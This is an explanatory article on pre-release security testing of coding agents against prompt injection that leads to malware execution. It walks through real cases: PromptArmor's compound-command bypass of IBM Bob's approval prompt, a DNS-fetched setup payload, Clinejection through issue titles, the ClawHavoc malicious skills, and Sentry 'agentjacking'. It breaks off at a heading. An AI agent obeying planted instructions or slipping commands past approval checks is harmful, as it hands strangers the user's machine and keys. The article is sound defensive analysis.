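# Testing coding agents before release against being tricked into running malicious code

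## How can text that a coding agent reads lead it to run malware?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly reading files, editing them and running commands, usually on a developer's own machine, until it has finished a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 40 widely used products of this kind to study in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. Strangers write much of what these agents read. A project's documentation, a comment in its code, a bug report or a web page can carry instructions meant for the agent and not for the person using it. An agent that follows them may fetch and start an attacker's program, which then runs with the permissions of the agent or its user. This is called malicious code execution. Vendors need to know before release how easily it happens to their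 product, and the answer depends on which part of the agent fails.

### The agent loop

Every coding agent has two parts. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text and, in the words of *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), "never acts on its own". The harness is the conventional software around it, which gathers the model's context (the text the model receives), offers it tools and decides which actions may run. Together they go round five steps:

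1. Gather context. The harness assembles the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the conversation so far and material from the project.
2. Plan. The model processes all this and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to open a file, change one or run a command.
3. Authorise. The harness checks the tool call against its rules. It may show an approval prompt, a request that the user allow the action before it goes ahead.
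4. Execute. The harness carries out the action.
5. Read the result. The harness adds the output to the context and queries the model again.

The model only does the planning, and the loop ends when it returns an answer with no tool call in it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, mentions that OpenAI's agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request. Each new query includes what came before, so a sentence from a file that the agent opened at the third call is still in the context at the thirtieth. But when a session grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A developer who began by forbidding the agent to install anything can't count on that instruction still being in the context an hour later.

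According to the same documentation, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes this kind of arrangement as a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that holds privileges and can end up using them for someone who has none. The harness holds the user's privileges, and the model picks which files the harness accesses and which commands it runs.

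### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The harness converts the whole context into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. This sequence mixes text from sources that deserve very different degrees of trust. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process all of it, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Harnesses do label the text; Codex, for example, gives each item a role, with the system message ranked highest, followed by the developer's messages and then the user's. But a label is only one more cue that the model has learned in training to give some weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by how a text reads, not by its label.

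Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack that programmers know how to prevent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the same fix won't work for language models. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the website passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no built-in distinction between commands and data for such a fix to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. The article recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting what it can do when confused.

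*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks can become, and a harness can still refuse an action that a misled model proposes.

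Another difficulty is that developers want agents to follow instructions in files, which no redesign of the model would change. Claude Code loads a file of project conventions at the start of every session so that the model will follow them. Bouras and colleagues class such a file as untrusted when it comes with the repository (the project's shared folder of code and its history), because any contributor can change it. But requiring the agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a file would defeat the purpose of the conventions file.

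### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who carries out the attack. In direct injection, the system's primary user supplies text that overrides the application designer's instructions. In indirect injection, a third party controls something that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. Direct injection gains an attacker very little on a developer's own laptop, where the user can already run any program, but indirect injection gives a stranger the user's access. The distinction is less clear when an agent works unattended on messages from the public. Zhu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the title of a bug report led an agent to run commands in a copy of the system that sorts bug reports for the coding tool Cline.

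A planted instruction becomes a successful attack only if the model follows it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses this distinction because a detector may correctly flag hostile text that the model would have ignored. Chance also affects the outcome. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) treats each run from an identical starting point as a new random draw, so the same planted sentence can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

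### An invented example

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar open-source project and asks her agent to explain it. Her request doesn't require the agent to run a program.

The harness first loads the project's documentation. One page, written by a contributor the maintainers hardly knew, presents an outside program as part of the project's setup. Safeguards could already have stopped the attack. The developer could have opened the project on a disposable machine, or the harness could have waited to load the project's files until she confirmed that she trusted their source. A filter for planted instructions might also have caught the passage.

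The model now has her request and the stranger's passage in one sequence, and it returns a tool call to download and run the program. A model better trained against prompt injection might have described the passage to her instead of following it, and perhaps warned her about it.

The tool call goes to the harness for authorisation, the step where the most safeguards could apply. An approval prompt would have given the developer a chance to wonder why an explanation needs a download. An allowlist, a list of commands or destinations permitted in advance, might not have included this one. An action classifier, a model that approves or rejects each proposed action in place of the user, might have blocked it. Bouras and colleagues propose that the harness also set permissions based on the user's request and the names of the project's files before the agent reads any of the files, so that their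 contents cannot widen those permissions. A request for an explanation would be unlikely to yield permission to start a downloaded program. But this developer, tired of prompts, has switched on auto-approve, a setting that lets actions run without them, and the call goes through.

The harness runs the agent's command. A sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach, could have blocked the download or let the program run without access to anything worth stealing. Without a sandbox, the program runs with all of the developer's permissions.

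Finally, the harness adds the program's output to the context, where it looks like a routine success message. The model then goes on to explain the repository. Its explanation may well be accurate, so the developer has no reason to look further. Monitoring the log of the agent's actions could still reveal the attack at this point, but only in time to limit the damage. Empirical results on how often each of these barriers holds in practice are uneven.

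### What the attacker gains

Bouras and colleagues note that an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history and install packages, all with the user's privileges. On a developer's machine, the secrets are likely to include access keys for cloud servers, databases and code-hosting accounts. A stolen key works until somebody cancels it, even if the developer has cleaned the machine. Private source code is commercially valuable, and an attacker can search it for weaknesses in the finished product.

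The most far-reaching thing an attacker can gain is access to software that other people install. A developer who can publish a package, or approve a change to one, can unknowingly pass the attacker's code to everyone who installs the next version. Bouras and colleagues open with a case in which an attacker gets into a product without any malware on the developer's machine. Text planted in a test's output leads an agent to replace the project's signing key, the secret used to prove that login tokens are genuine, with one the attacker holds. Once that change is in the code, the attacker can forge logins to the product.

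### Three causes that are easy to confuse

In the invented example, the harness did what its settings allowed. The fault was in the plan, because planted text had changed the model's output. News reports describe other failures in almost the same words.

One way is through an ordinary bug in the harness. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents in September 2026, four of them still unpatched at the time. The harness automatically called a standard developer tool, which applied settings from inside the repository. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) explains that a command supplied by the repository could therefore run as the user, outside the sandbox and with no approval prompt. In Claude Code, it ran before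 the user had accepted the prompt about trusting the folder. The attack didn't depend on persuading the model, and Manifold wrote that "the vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new". *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes a related flaw, also reported by Manifold, in a Cursor feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working files. The feature's setup step ran commands from the repository without asking the user.

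A coding agent can also run malware by installing a malicious package that the user would have installed anyway. Most software depends on packages, pieces of reusable code that a project downloads from public collections, and installing one can run code that its author supplied. In some tasks in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, an installation or check that the user's legitimate request required could by itself send a dummy secret to an outside server, so an agent could leak the secret by doing exactly what its user wanted. Running a project's tests carries a similar risk, since the tests load the project's code.

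Two hypothetical questions help to sort the cases.

| Cause | Would a model that ignored every planted instruction have prevented it? | Could it have happened to a developer working by hand? | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded model | Yes | Only if the text had deceived her too | Training of the model, and limits in the harness on what a misled model can do |
| Harness bug | No | Sometimes, if she had run the same underlying tool herself | The code of the harness |
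| Malicious package | No | Yes | Package collections, checks on dependencies, isolation of installs |

Real attacks can combine these causes. Bouras and colleagues cite CurXecute, a 2025 flaw in Cursor in which injected text led the agent to create a configuration file, whose presence then led to code execution. Either a more resistant model or a stricter harness would have stopped the attack. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes the Miasma worm, a self-spreading program that planted files for several coding agents, editors and package managers at once. Some of the files took effect when a developer opened a folder, and others when she installed dependencies. A model's good record against planted instructions is no evidence about the other two causes, so vendors need to test for those separately.

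### Release stages

Software vendors usually release a product in stages. During internal use, only the vendor's staff run it. In a closed beta, invited users try it before it is finished. In a public preview, anyone can use it, though the vendor labels it unfinished. At general availability, the vendor offers it to all customers as a finished product. The label changes what users may expect of the vendor, but an agent in beta can have the same permissions on a developer's machine as a finished one, and the harm to any single victim can be just as bad.

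During internal use, a flaw exposes few people, and the vendor can withdraw the agent the same day. But those people may have access to the vendor's code and release systems, so one compromised employee could endanger every later user. In a closed beta, the vendor still knows who the users are and can warn each of them. Outsiders also examine the product for the first time, as when researchers found flaws in IBM's agent Bob. But the invited users may well be using the agent for real work, on machines that hold real keys.

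Anyone can install a public preview, including attackers, who can then practise on it, and the vendor may have no way to reach everyone who has a vulnerable copy. Previews also tend to change quickly, so test results soon go out of date. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Claude Code's documentation describes a mild example. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start by default in a mode where a classifier, instead of the user, reviews most actions. Earlier versions started that way only on certain subscription plans. Tests run with approval prompts switched on would be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour under the newer default.

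Once the agent is generally available, companies install it across whole departments and build it into automated processes that nobody watches. Some will still be running an old version months after the vendor has fixed a flaw. Attackers also have more reason to plant hostile text in a popular project when a large share of the people who download it will have an agent read it for them.

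## What did researchers find in IBM's Bob during its closed beta?

Bob is IBM's coding agent for companies. Developers can use it in a code editor, Bob IDE, or through a command-line program, Bob Shell. In January 2026, while Bob was in closed beta, the security company PromptArmor showed that text planted in a repository could lead Bob Shell to download and run malware. The attack required only that the user had chosen "always allow" for at least one command, however harmless. IBM made Bob generally available less than four months later, and its release notes and security bulletins don't make clear whether it had fixed the flaw by then.

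### From 100 developers to general availability

Bob began as an internal tool, which 100 IBM developers started using in June 2025, according to IBM (2026). *Announcing IBM Project Bob*, by Sundaresan, IBM's general manager for automation and AI, later announced a preview, reported that over 6,000 IBM developers were using Bob, and invited outsiders to join a waitlist. IT Jungle (2025) reported in October that IBM had no date for a finished product and would offer the preview to a limited number of customers. IBM called this stage a preview, but outsiders had to be selected to get in, and PromptArmor called it a closed beta.

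The security features that Sundaresan advertised at that point mostly concerned the code that Bob helps to write. For instance, Bob would scan it for known weaknesses and suggest repairs. Such scans protect the software's eventual users but do little for a developer whose agent has just read a malicious file.

PromptArmor published its report in early January 2026. IBM released version 1.0.0 of Bob about eleven weeks later, on 24 March, according to Techzine's *IBM Bob aims to make vibe coding enterprise ready*. IBM announced general availability on 28 April. By then, according to IBM, more than 80,000 of its employees were using Bob.

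Early users applied Bob to real projects. Sundaresan said IBM's developers were using it to modernise old systems, build new applications and do security work. The launch announcement also included results from outside customers, who must have had earlier access. Ernst & Young was using Bob on its global tax platform, and APIS IT had used it on critical government systems. IBM gives no dates for this work, so some of it may have begun after January.

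### How the attack worked

PromptArmor's *IBM AI ('Bob') Downloads and Executes Malware* describes a demonstration in which a user opens an unfamiliar repository and asks Bob to explain it. The repository's introductory page contains a passage that misleads Bob about its task, and Bob follows the passage's instructions. It repeatedly asks the user for permission to run a command that only prints text. At the third request, the user chooses "always allow".

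The model then proposes a longer command that starts with the harmless one but also fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Bob's harness recognised only the harmless part, found that the user had already allowed it, and ran the whole command without asking the user again.

Bob had safeguards against this. When the model proposed several commands joined together, the harness was supposed to identify each one and ask the user about all of them. It also refused certain commands that had others nested inside them. PromptArmor found that the first safeguard missed one way of joining commands and the second missed one way of nesting them. Both gaps would have mattered less if the harness had asked the user whenever it couldn't fully interpret a command.

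PromptArmor's evidence for this part of the attack is strong. It published screenshots in which the approval prompt for a compound command showed only the harmless part, and it identified the missing case in the harness's code. The model's part is harder to assess. PromptArmor doesn't give the number of attempts, so its report shows that the attack can succeed but not how often. The result may also depend on the model. IBM said at launch that Bob sends each task to one of several models, including Anthropic's Claude, Mistral's open models and IBM's own Granite, and PromptArmor doesn't name the one that followed the planted text. Even a low success rate would be a concern, because the harness is conventional code and will fail the same way every time. An attacker who plants text in a popular repository therefore only needs the model to follow it on some of its visits.

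The attack therefore combined a tricked model with a bug in the harness. Without the bug, the harness would have shown the user a prompt that named the download. She might still have approved it, especially after several tedious requests, but her approval would have applied to what actually ran.

PromptArmor lists ransomware, spyware and the theft of login details among the possible consequences. It demonstrated how an attacker could deliver such malware but did not report any victims.

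PromptArmor also found that the editor version could leak data without a click from the user, because it automatically loaded images, diagrams and certain reference files from outside addresses that an attacker could monitor. It could load the reference files before the user had accepted the edit that contained the address.

### How much responsibility did the user bear?

In documentation that PromptArmor quotes, IBM had warned users that auto-approved commands were high risk and could cause harm. IBM still calls command-line access "particularly dangerous" in its *Security guidelines* for Bob, and advises users to permit specific commands and avoid wildcards, which cover many commands at once.

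Some commentators thought this condition made the finding much less serious. TechRadar's *IBM's AI 'Bob' could be manipulated to download and execute malware* called it a "major caveat", described it as granting broad permissions, and doubted that even careless users would do so.

This objection is weaker than it looks. The user in the demonstration permitted only one command, which prints text, and she didn't use a wildcard. This is close to what IBM's own guidance recommends. The attacker also didn't need a victim who had already chosen this setting, because the planted text led the model to keep asking until the user chose it. A developer who has just been asked the same pointless question three times has good reason to want the questions to stop.

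Permanent approval was also an ordinary way of using Bob. In *IBM Project Bob*, a discussion on IBM's community site, one commenter suggests "allow always" as an option for users who are comfortable with harmless uses of git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The commenter warns that the approval would also cover uses of git that can destroy work. A user can discover that risk by learning what git does, but even a full understanding of a command that prints text would not have revealed that approving it could let a different program run.

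PromptArmor's managing director, Shankar Krishnan, told the press that the approval step "only ends up validating an allow-listed safe command" while more sensitive commands run (Apostol, 2026, *IBM Bob Prompt Injection Vulnerability*). Krishnan added that Claude would have asked for consent to the whole compound command, so the failure was avoidable even in a tool that lets users approve commands in advance.

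The screenshots suggest that even a user who never chose "always allow" could have been misled. If the prompt for the compound command named only the harmless part, she might have approved it once, with the same result. She could have avoided this by reading the command closely, but an approval prompt is of little use if its description leaves out the dangerous part. PromptArmor presented its attack as depending on "always allow" and didn't demonstrate this variant.

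IBM warned users about the commands they choose to approve, but not that Bob might misidentify those commands. By calling the setting high-risk, IBM did tell users that the safeguards might not hold. Vendors also run closed betas partly so that outsiders can find flaws like this one.

### Why PromptArmor published, and when IBM knew

PromptArmor said it published its findings because users should know about the "acute risks" of Bob before its full release, and it hoped IBM would add protections by then. Security researchers disagree about whether to publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. PromptArmor also had a commercial interest, because its report advertises a service it sells for monitoring the AI products of its customers' suppliers. That is a reason to be careful with its more general claims about danger, but not to doubt the screenshots, which other beta users could have checked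 against their own copies of Bob.

PromptArmor's report does not include a timeline of when the researchers contacted IBM and how it responded, though reports of this kind often do. Apostol wrote on 8 January that IBM had "allegedly" been notified, but did not say when, so it is unclear whether IBM had weeks to work on the problem before PromptArmor published, or no time at all.

### What IBM promised at the launch

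In its April announcement, IBM presented security as one of Bob's main attractions, with controls "built in from day one". It listed prompt normalisation, scanning for sensitive data, real-time policy enforcement and AI red-teaming. The announcement does not mention PromptArmor's findings, but Techzine covered them in its report on the launch the same day and called the January episode a "false start".

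The four controls are hard to evaluate from IBM's description. Enforcing policies in real time could stop an attack like PromptArmor's if the policies applied to every part of a compound command, but not if they relied on the same faulty reading of the command as the approval prompt. "Prompt normalisation" presumably means that Bob converts text into a standard form before the model receives it, which could expose some disguised instructions. It probably wouldn't have helped against PromptArmor's planted passage, which was on a page that anyone could open and read.

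The announcement's reference to red-teaming is ambiguous. IBM places it "directly within the development workflow", so it may be a feature that customers use to test the software they build, or it could mean that IBM's staff attacked Bob before releasing it. In either case, the announcement reports no results, such as an attack success rate or the number of attempts, and doesn't list the settings under which anyone tested the agent. A customer couldn't tell from it whether IBM had repeated PromptArmor's attack on the version it was selling.

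IBM also promoted the command-line version's record of Bob's actions, which was meant to make every action traceable. Such a record would help a company investigate an attack, but the attacker's program would already have run by the time anyone read it.

### Did IBM fix the flaw?

IBM's release notes do not show whether it repaired the flaw that PromptArmor found. IBM's *Changelog* (2026) for the command-line version begins with version 1.0.1, in March 2026, and no entry up to October describes the flaw. IBM may have repaired it in the beta or version 1.0.0, which the list leaves out. The repair could also be among the unspecified "security improvements" in version 1.0.5, from June.

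Several other changes could have made the attack harder. They appear in that list, in IBM's *Changelog* (2026) for the editor, and in two August announcements: IBM's *Bob Shell v2 leads this month's release* (2026) and a post by IBM (2026) introducing central controls for administrators.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on the January attack |
|---|---|---|
| June | The editor performs a security check before running a command | Unclear, since IBM doesn't explain what it checks |
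| August | The command-line version moves to a new agent and harness | Could have replaced the faulty code, but IBM doesn't mention it |
| August | The editor asks whether the user trusts a newly opened folder, and suspends settings and tools that come from untrusted ones | Little by itself, because the planted text was in ordinary documentation |
| August | The command-line version always asks before changing Bob's own settings | None, because the attack didn't change them |
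| August | Administrators can disable automatic approval for everyone in a company | Would probably remove the condition for the attack |

The change to Bob's settings blocks a related attack. Without it, a misled agent with auto-approve on could have given itself more permissions by editing a file, much as in the CurXecute attack on Cursor.

IBM's *Security guidelines* for the command-line version describe a more relevant protection, which disables automatic approval in any folder the user hasn't marked as trusted. This would have interrupted the attack as PromptArmor demonstrated it, if the user had declined to trust the repository. But a developer who wants all of Bob's features has a reason to trust it, and she has to decide before she can see any of Bob's output about the project. The protection also doesn't fix the approval prompt, which is misleading in any folder when it shows only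 part of a command.

Users can still list commands that Bob may run without asking, according to IBM's *Approval settings*, and IBM's *Auto-approving actions* still rates running commands as high risk. Neither fact shows that the flaw remains. Such a list is safe to the extent that the harness correctly identifies everything a command will do, which Bob's harness failed to do in January.

IBM's security bulletins are more specific than its release notes, but they cover a different type of problem. The 26 May bulletin lists 18 flaws that affected versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1, all in third-party components. Four had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but that score describes the component in general, so it doesn't establish that an attacker could have exploited the flaw through Bob. The 3 July bulletin lists eight more flaws, and the 14 August bulletin has three entries, including a withdrawn duplicate.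 None of the three bulletins includes PromptArmor's finding.

One entry from July does resemble the harness bugs that Manifold Security found in other coding agents. It concerns GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, in which a hostile repository could run commands without the user's approval when the agent used git. IBM listed it as affecting Bob up to version 1.0.2, presumably because Bob included some of the same code, and told customers to upgrade to version 2.0. In September, IBM switched off a git feature in Bob's command-line version for untrusted folders, and explained in the release note that the feature could have let a repository run its own code. IBM has therefore publicly described comparably serious flaws when it has fixed them.

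The January flaw's absence from IBM's bulletins doesn't show whether it has been fixed. IBM limits its bulletins to supported versions of a product, and a closed beta may never have counted as one. If IBM had fixed the flaw before version 1.0.0, there would have been no affected version to list. But IBM's policy is not to confirm a vulnerability publicly until it has analysed the product and issued a fix or some other mitigation, so the bulletins would also omit a flaw that it was still working on.

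Bob's release notes also don't describe any change to how the editor loads outside images, diagrams or reference files, which is how it leaked data. A company can look up which version of Bob fixes the flaws in third-party components, but to learn whether the flaws PromptArmor reported have been fixed, it would have to ask IBM or repeat the tests on a disposable machine.

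## Where does the hostile material come from?

To reach a coding agent, an attacker must put text or code where the agent will come across it. Zhu and colleagues sort these places into six categories by the resource the attacker controls. One category, the user's own messages, belongs to direct injection. The other five differ in who writes them and why agents read them, so a vendor that has tested one knows little about the rest.

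Published tests cover the five sources unevenly. Zhu and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks before building their own, which has 23 tasks and covers all five.

| What the attacker controls | Examples | Earlier benchmarks that cover it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files and issues | Setup notes, code comments, bug reports | 4 |
| Instruction files and skills | Project conventions, downloadable add-ons | 6 |
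| Tool interfaces | The text that explains a tool to the model | 2 |
| Knowledge and memory | Notes kept from earlier sessions | 0 |
| External services and packages | Monitoring systems, code a project downloads | 1 |

### Repository files

An agent has to read a repository to work on it. If a user asks it to get a project running, it follows the setup notes, and when a step fails it reads the error message and tries the fix given there, as a competent developer would. The user wants the setup instructions carried out, so a model that distrusted every command in a file would be useless for this job. An attacker who writes the setup notes may therefore not need to divert the agent from its task, as the passage planted for IBM's Bob had to do when the agent was asked to explain a project.

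In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated an attack through an ordinary-looking repository. A developer asked Claude Code to set up the repository. The agent installed the project's requirements, tried to use the program and got an error message that named a setup step it had skipped. When the agent ran that step, a script fetched a short text from a source the attacker controlled and ran it as a command. This gave the attacker an interactive session on the machine with the developer's permissions. The developer's screen showed two lines of routine setup messages.

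This was a demonstration with no victims. Hall and Engelbrecht don't give the number of attempts, and their report includes no reply from Anthropic. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command. That could mean the agent ran without approval prompts, or that a prompt appeared but showed only the innocent-looking setup step.

The attack is called indirect prompt injection, but it is a borderline case. A developer working by hand would probably have run the same setup step and lost control of her machine too, as she would with a malicious package. A model that ignored every instruction in the repository would have been safe, but it would not have done what the user asked.

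### Why inspection can miss code that arrives later

Many companies scan outside code before their developers use it. A scanner looks for known malware and suspicious patterns, and a human reviewer may also read the files, but both check the repository only as it is at that moment. In the 0DIN demonstration, the harmful command was never in the repository. The attacker kept it in a record in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find each other's addresses, and the script fetched it only while running. An attacker can change such a record without touching the repository, so a reviewer could fetch the text, find it harmless and approve a project that becomes dangerous the next day. Monitoring the network wouldn't help much, because the fetch looks like an ordinary address lookup.

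The script that fetched the text and ran it was in the repository, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in concluding that no scanner would ever catch this attack. A scanner could flag any script that runs whatever it has just downloaded, even though it couldn't determine what that code would be. But many legitimate installers also run code they have just downloaded, so a company would have to accept many false alarms or forbid a common practice.

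One recommendation is that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. A harness can display a script fairly easily, but fetched text is harder because the harness has to download it first and then run that same copy. If the script downloads it again, the attacker can supply something different the second time.

A vendor that tested only whether its agent notices hostile text in files would have learned nothing about this attack, because each file looks like an ordinary part of a setup. The tester has to record which programs start and which addresses they contact while the agent completes the whole setup on a disposable machine. Some test repositories should also depend on outside content that changes between the inspection and the run.

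### Issues and unattended agents

Issues are the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue, while a change to a file usually needs a maintainer's approval. Agents read issues when developers ask them for help with reported bugs. Some projects also have an agent sort new issues as they arrive, with nobody watching.

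Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up such a triage system for its own repository on 21 December 2025. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could open an issue, and Anthropic's Claude, which could run commands, would analyse it. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that instructions in an issue's title could lead the agent to install and run a stranger's program. The system inserted the title directly into the model's prompt, next to Cline's own instructions. When Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, the model complied every time, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were.

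The triage job could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly release and held the keys for publishing it. An attacker who controlled the triage job could obtain those keys by leaving altered files in the shared storage for the release job to pick up.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the triage system within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. It deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry where developers get Cline's command-line program, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown party used that key to publish an altered version of the program, which stayed up for about eight hours. The altered version installed one extra program, OpenClaw, a legitimate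 open-source AI agent that Cline's users hadn't asked for.

The unauthorised release was therefore a real attack, but nobody has shown how the attacker got the key. Khan found signs that someone tampered with the shared storage between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the triage system "the most obvious path" in, but the injection has been shown to work only on his copy.

Cline does not say how many people installed the altered version. It reports that no malicious code reached users and that its editor extensions were unaffected. Khan had warned that malware could reach millions of developers, but that warning mainly concerned the extensions, whose publishing keys Cline did replace in time.

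In its post-mortem, Cline accepts that the old arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that anyone could run commands on the machine that handled triage. Cline has promised that any future automation of this kind will be read-only. A tester who looked only at the triage job's permissions could have judged it safe, because the danger became visible only in the jobs connected to it. A test of an unattended agent therefore has to cover any other systems that use files the agent can write. The test material should include titles and comments as well as files.

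### Instruction files and skills

A harness loads instruction files, such as the project conventions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session, so that the agent will follow them. A skill is a similar file, or a small bundle of files and scripts, that equips an agent for a particular task, and users can download skills from public collections. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority. Once a user installs a malicious skill, its author can use every account and file that the agent can reach.

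The largest public case is a real attack on ClawHub, the collection of skills for OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub let anyone upload skills by default. At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills covered subjects such as cryptocurrency and YouTube, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own tool. Their documentation looked professional and included instructions to install another program first, which was malware. On Apple computers, the malware matched a known family that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and which its makers sell for $500 to $1,000 a month.

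Of the remaining six, three offered a fake login tool. Two hid a backdoor in the middle of code that otherwise seemed to work, and normal use of the skill triggered it. The last was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, though their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, gives a total of at least 1,184. The totals depend on the date and on what each company classes as malicious, and they don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

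Koi's evidence also doesn't show that agents obeyed planted instructions. The instructions it traced told users to download a file or copy a script, so ClawHavoc was mainly a fraud against users, carried out through a collection built for agents. But an agent with permission to run commands could have followed the same instructions by itself, without the attacker rewriting the page.

In response, OpenClaw added a way to report skills and arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every skill on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, a language model examines the whole package and summarises what its code does. ClawHub blocks skills judged malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and approves the rest. It repeats the scan every day.

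OpenClaw acknowledges that the scan may miss a skill that simply asks the agent to do something harmful, because an instruction in plain language matches no known malware. The scanning model also has to read the skill, so text written to mislead an agent might mislead the scanner too. Repeating the scan daily helps if the author later changes the skill. It helps less if the skill stays the same while the program it links to changes, although the scan can flag that a skill downloads outside code.

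Testing a skill therefore means using it as well as installing it, because the two backdoored skills would have seemed harmless until somebody ran a search. Testers should also check what happens when a skill is updated after the user has accepted it. Another concern is which instruction files the harness loads automatically, especially from a repository the user has just downloaded.

### Tool descriptions and outputs

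The harness gives the model a description of each tool's purpose and how to call it. The description is in the context before the agent opens any file, and the model has to follow it to use the tool correctly. The vendor writes the descriptions for its built-in tools, but many other tools now come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A supplier that runs its own MCP server can change a description after the user has approved the tool. A tester should make such a change and check whether the harness detects it.

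A tool's output may contain text written by a stranger, even though it seems reliable because the agent requested it from a service the user chose to connect. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack of this kind through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites send these reports from their visitors' browsers, so the key for submitting them is visible in each site's code. Tenet used such keys to submit false reports, each with a made-up fix formatted like Sentry's advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent retrieved the false report through MCP and followed its instructions, which ran the attacker's program with the developer's permissions. Tenet called this attack "agentjacking".

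Agentjacking was a demonstration by the researchers themselves, but it apparently went beyond their laboratory. Tenet describes "controlled testing" in which more than 100 agents acted on planted errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The Hacker News (2026) describes the same work as tests against more than 100 organisations with a success rate of 85%. These accounts don't make clear whether the 85% refers to organisations, agents or individual reports, and the press coverage doesn't mention whether the organisations had agreed to take part.

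Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. That number measures exposure, not harm, because a visible key endangers developers only if somebody at the organisation has connected a coding agent to Sentry, and there is no way to tell that from the key. More worryingly, Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that coding agents ran the planted program even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data.

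Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one string. Its position is partly reasonable, because a visitor's browser can't keep a key secret and no filter can recognise every way of phrasing an instruction. But Sentry decides how its MCP server presents a report, and could mark which parts came from outside. That might help only a little, because Ye and colleagues found that models rely on style more than on labels.

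Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes a follow-up that Tenet presented in August. Tenet applied the same method to Datadog, a monitoring service, and to Cloudflare, whose firewall filters web traffic. The firewall copies the requests it blocks into a log, so an agent that reviews the log reads the attacker's words. The Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the setup that Cloudflare recommends. The article's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable is much less well supported. It seems to be based on the share of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), and many of them may never have connected an agent to either.

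Tenet's advice in August also undercuts its June claim that the attack was invisible to every security control. Tenet recommended blocking outbound network access by default, and said this alone would stop the attacker's download and the data leak. The company specialises in securing AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to describe older protections as useless.

In one variant, Sentry's own AI assistant, Seer, read a false report and repeated the invented remedy as its own conclusion, which the coding agent then accepted. Testers should therefore treat the output of other AI systems as untrusted if those systems read material from strangers. They should also list every field in every connected service that an outsider can write to, including support tickets and firewall logs, and place test instructions in each.

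### Stored memory

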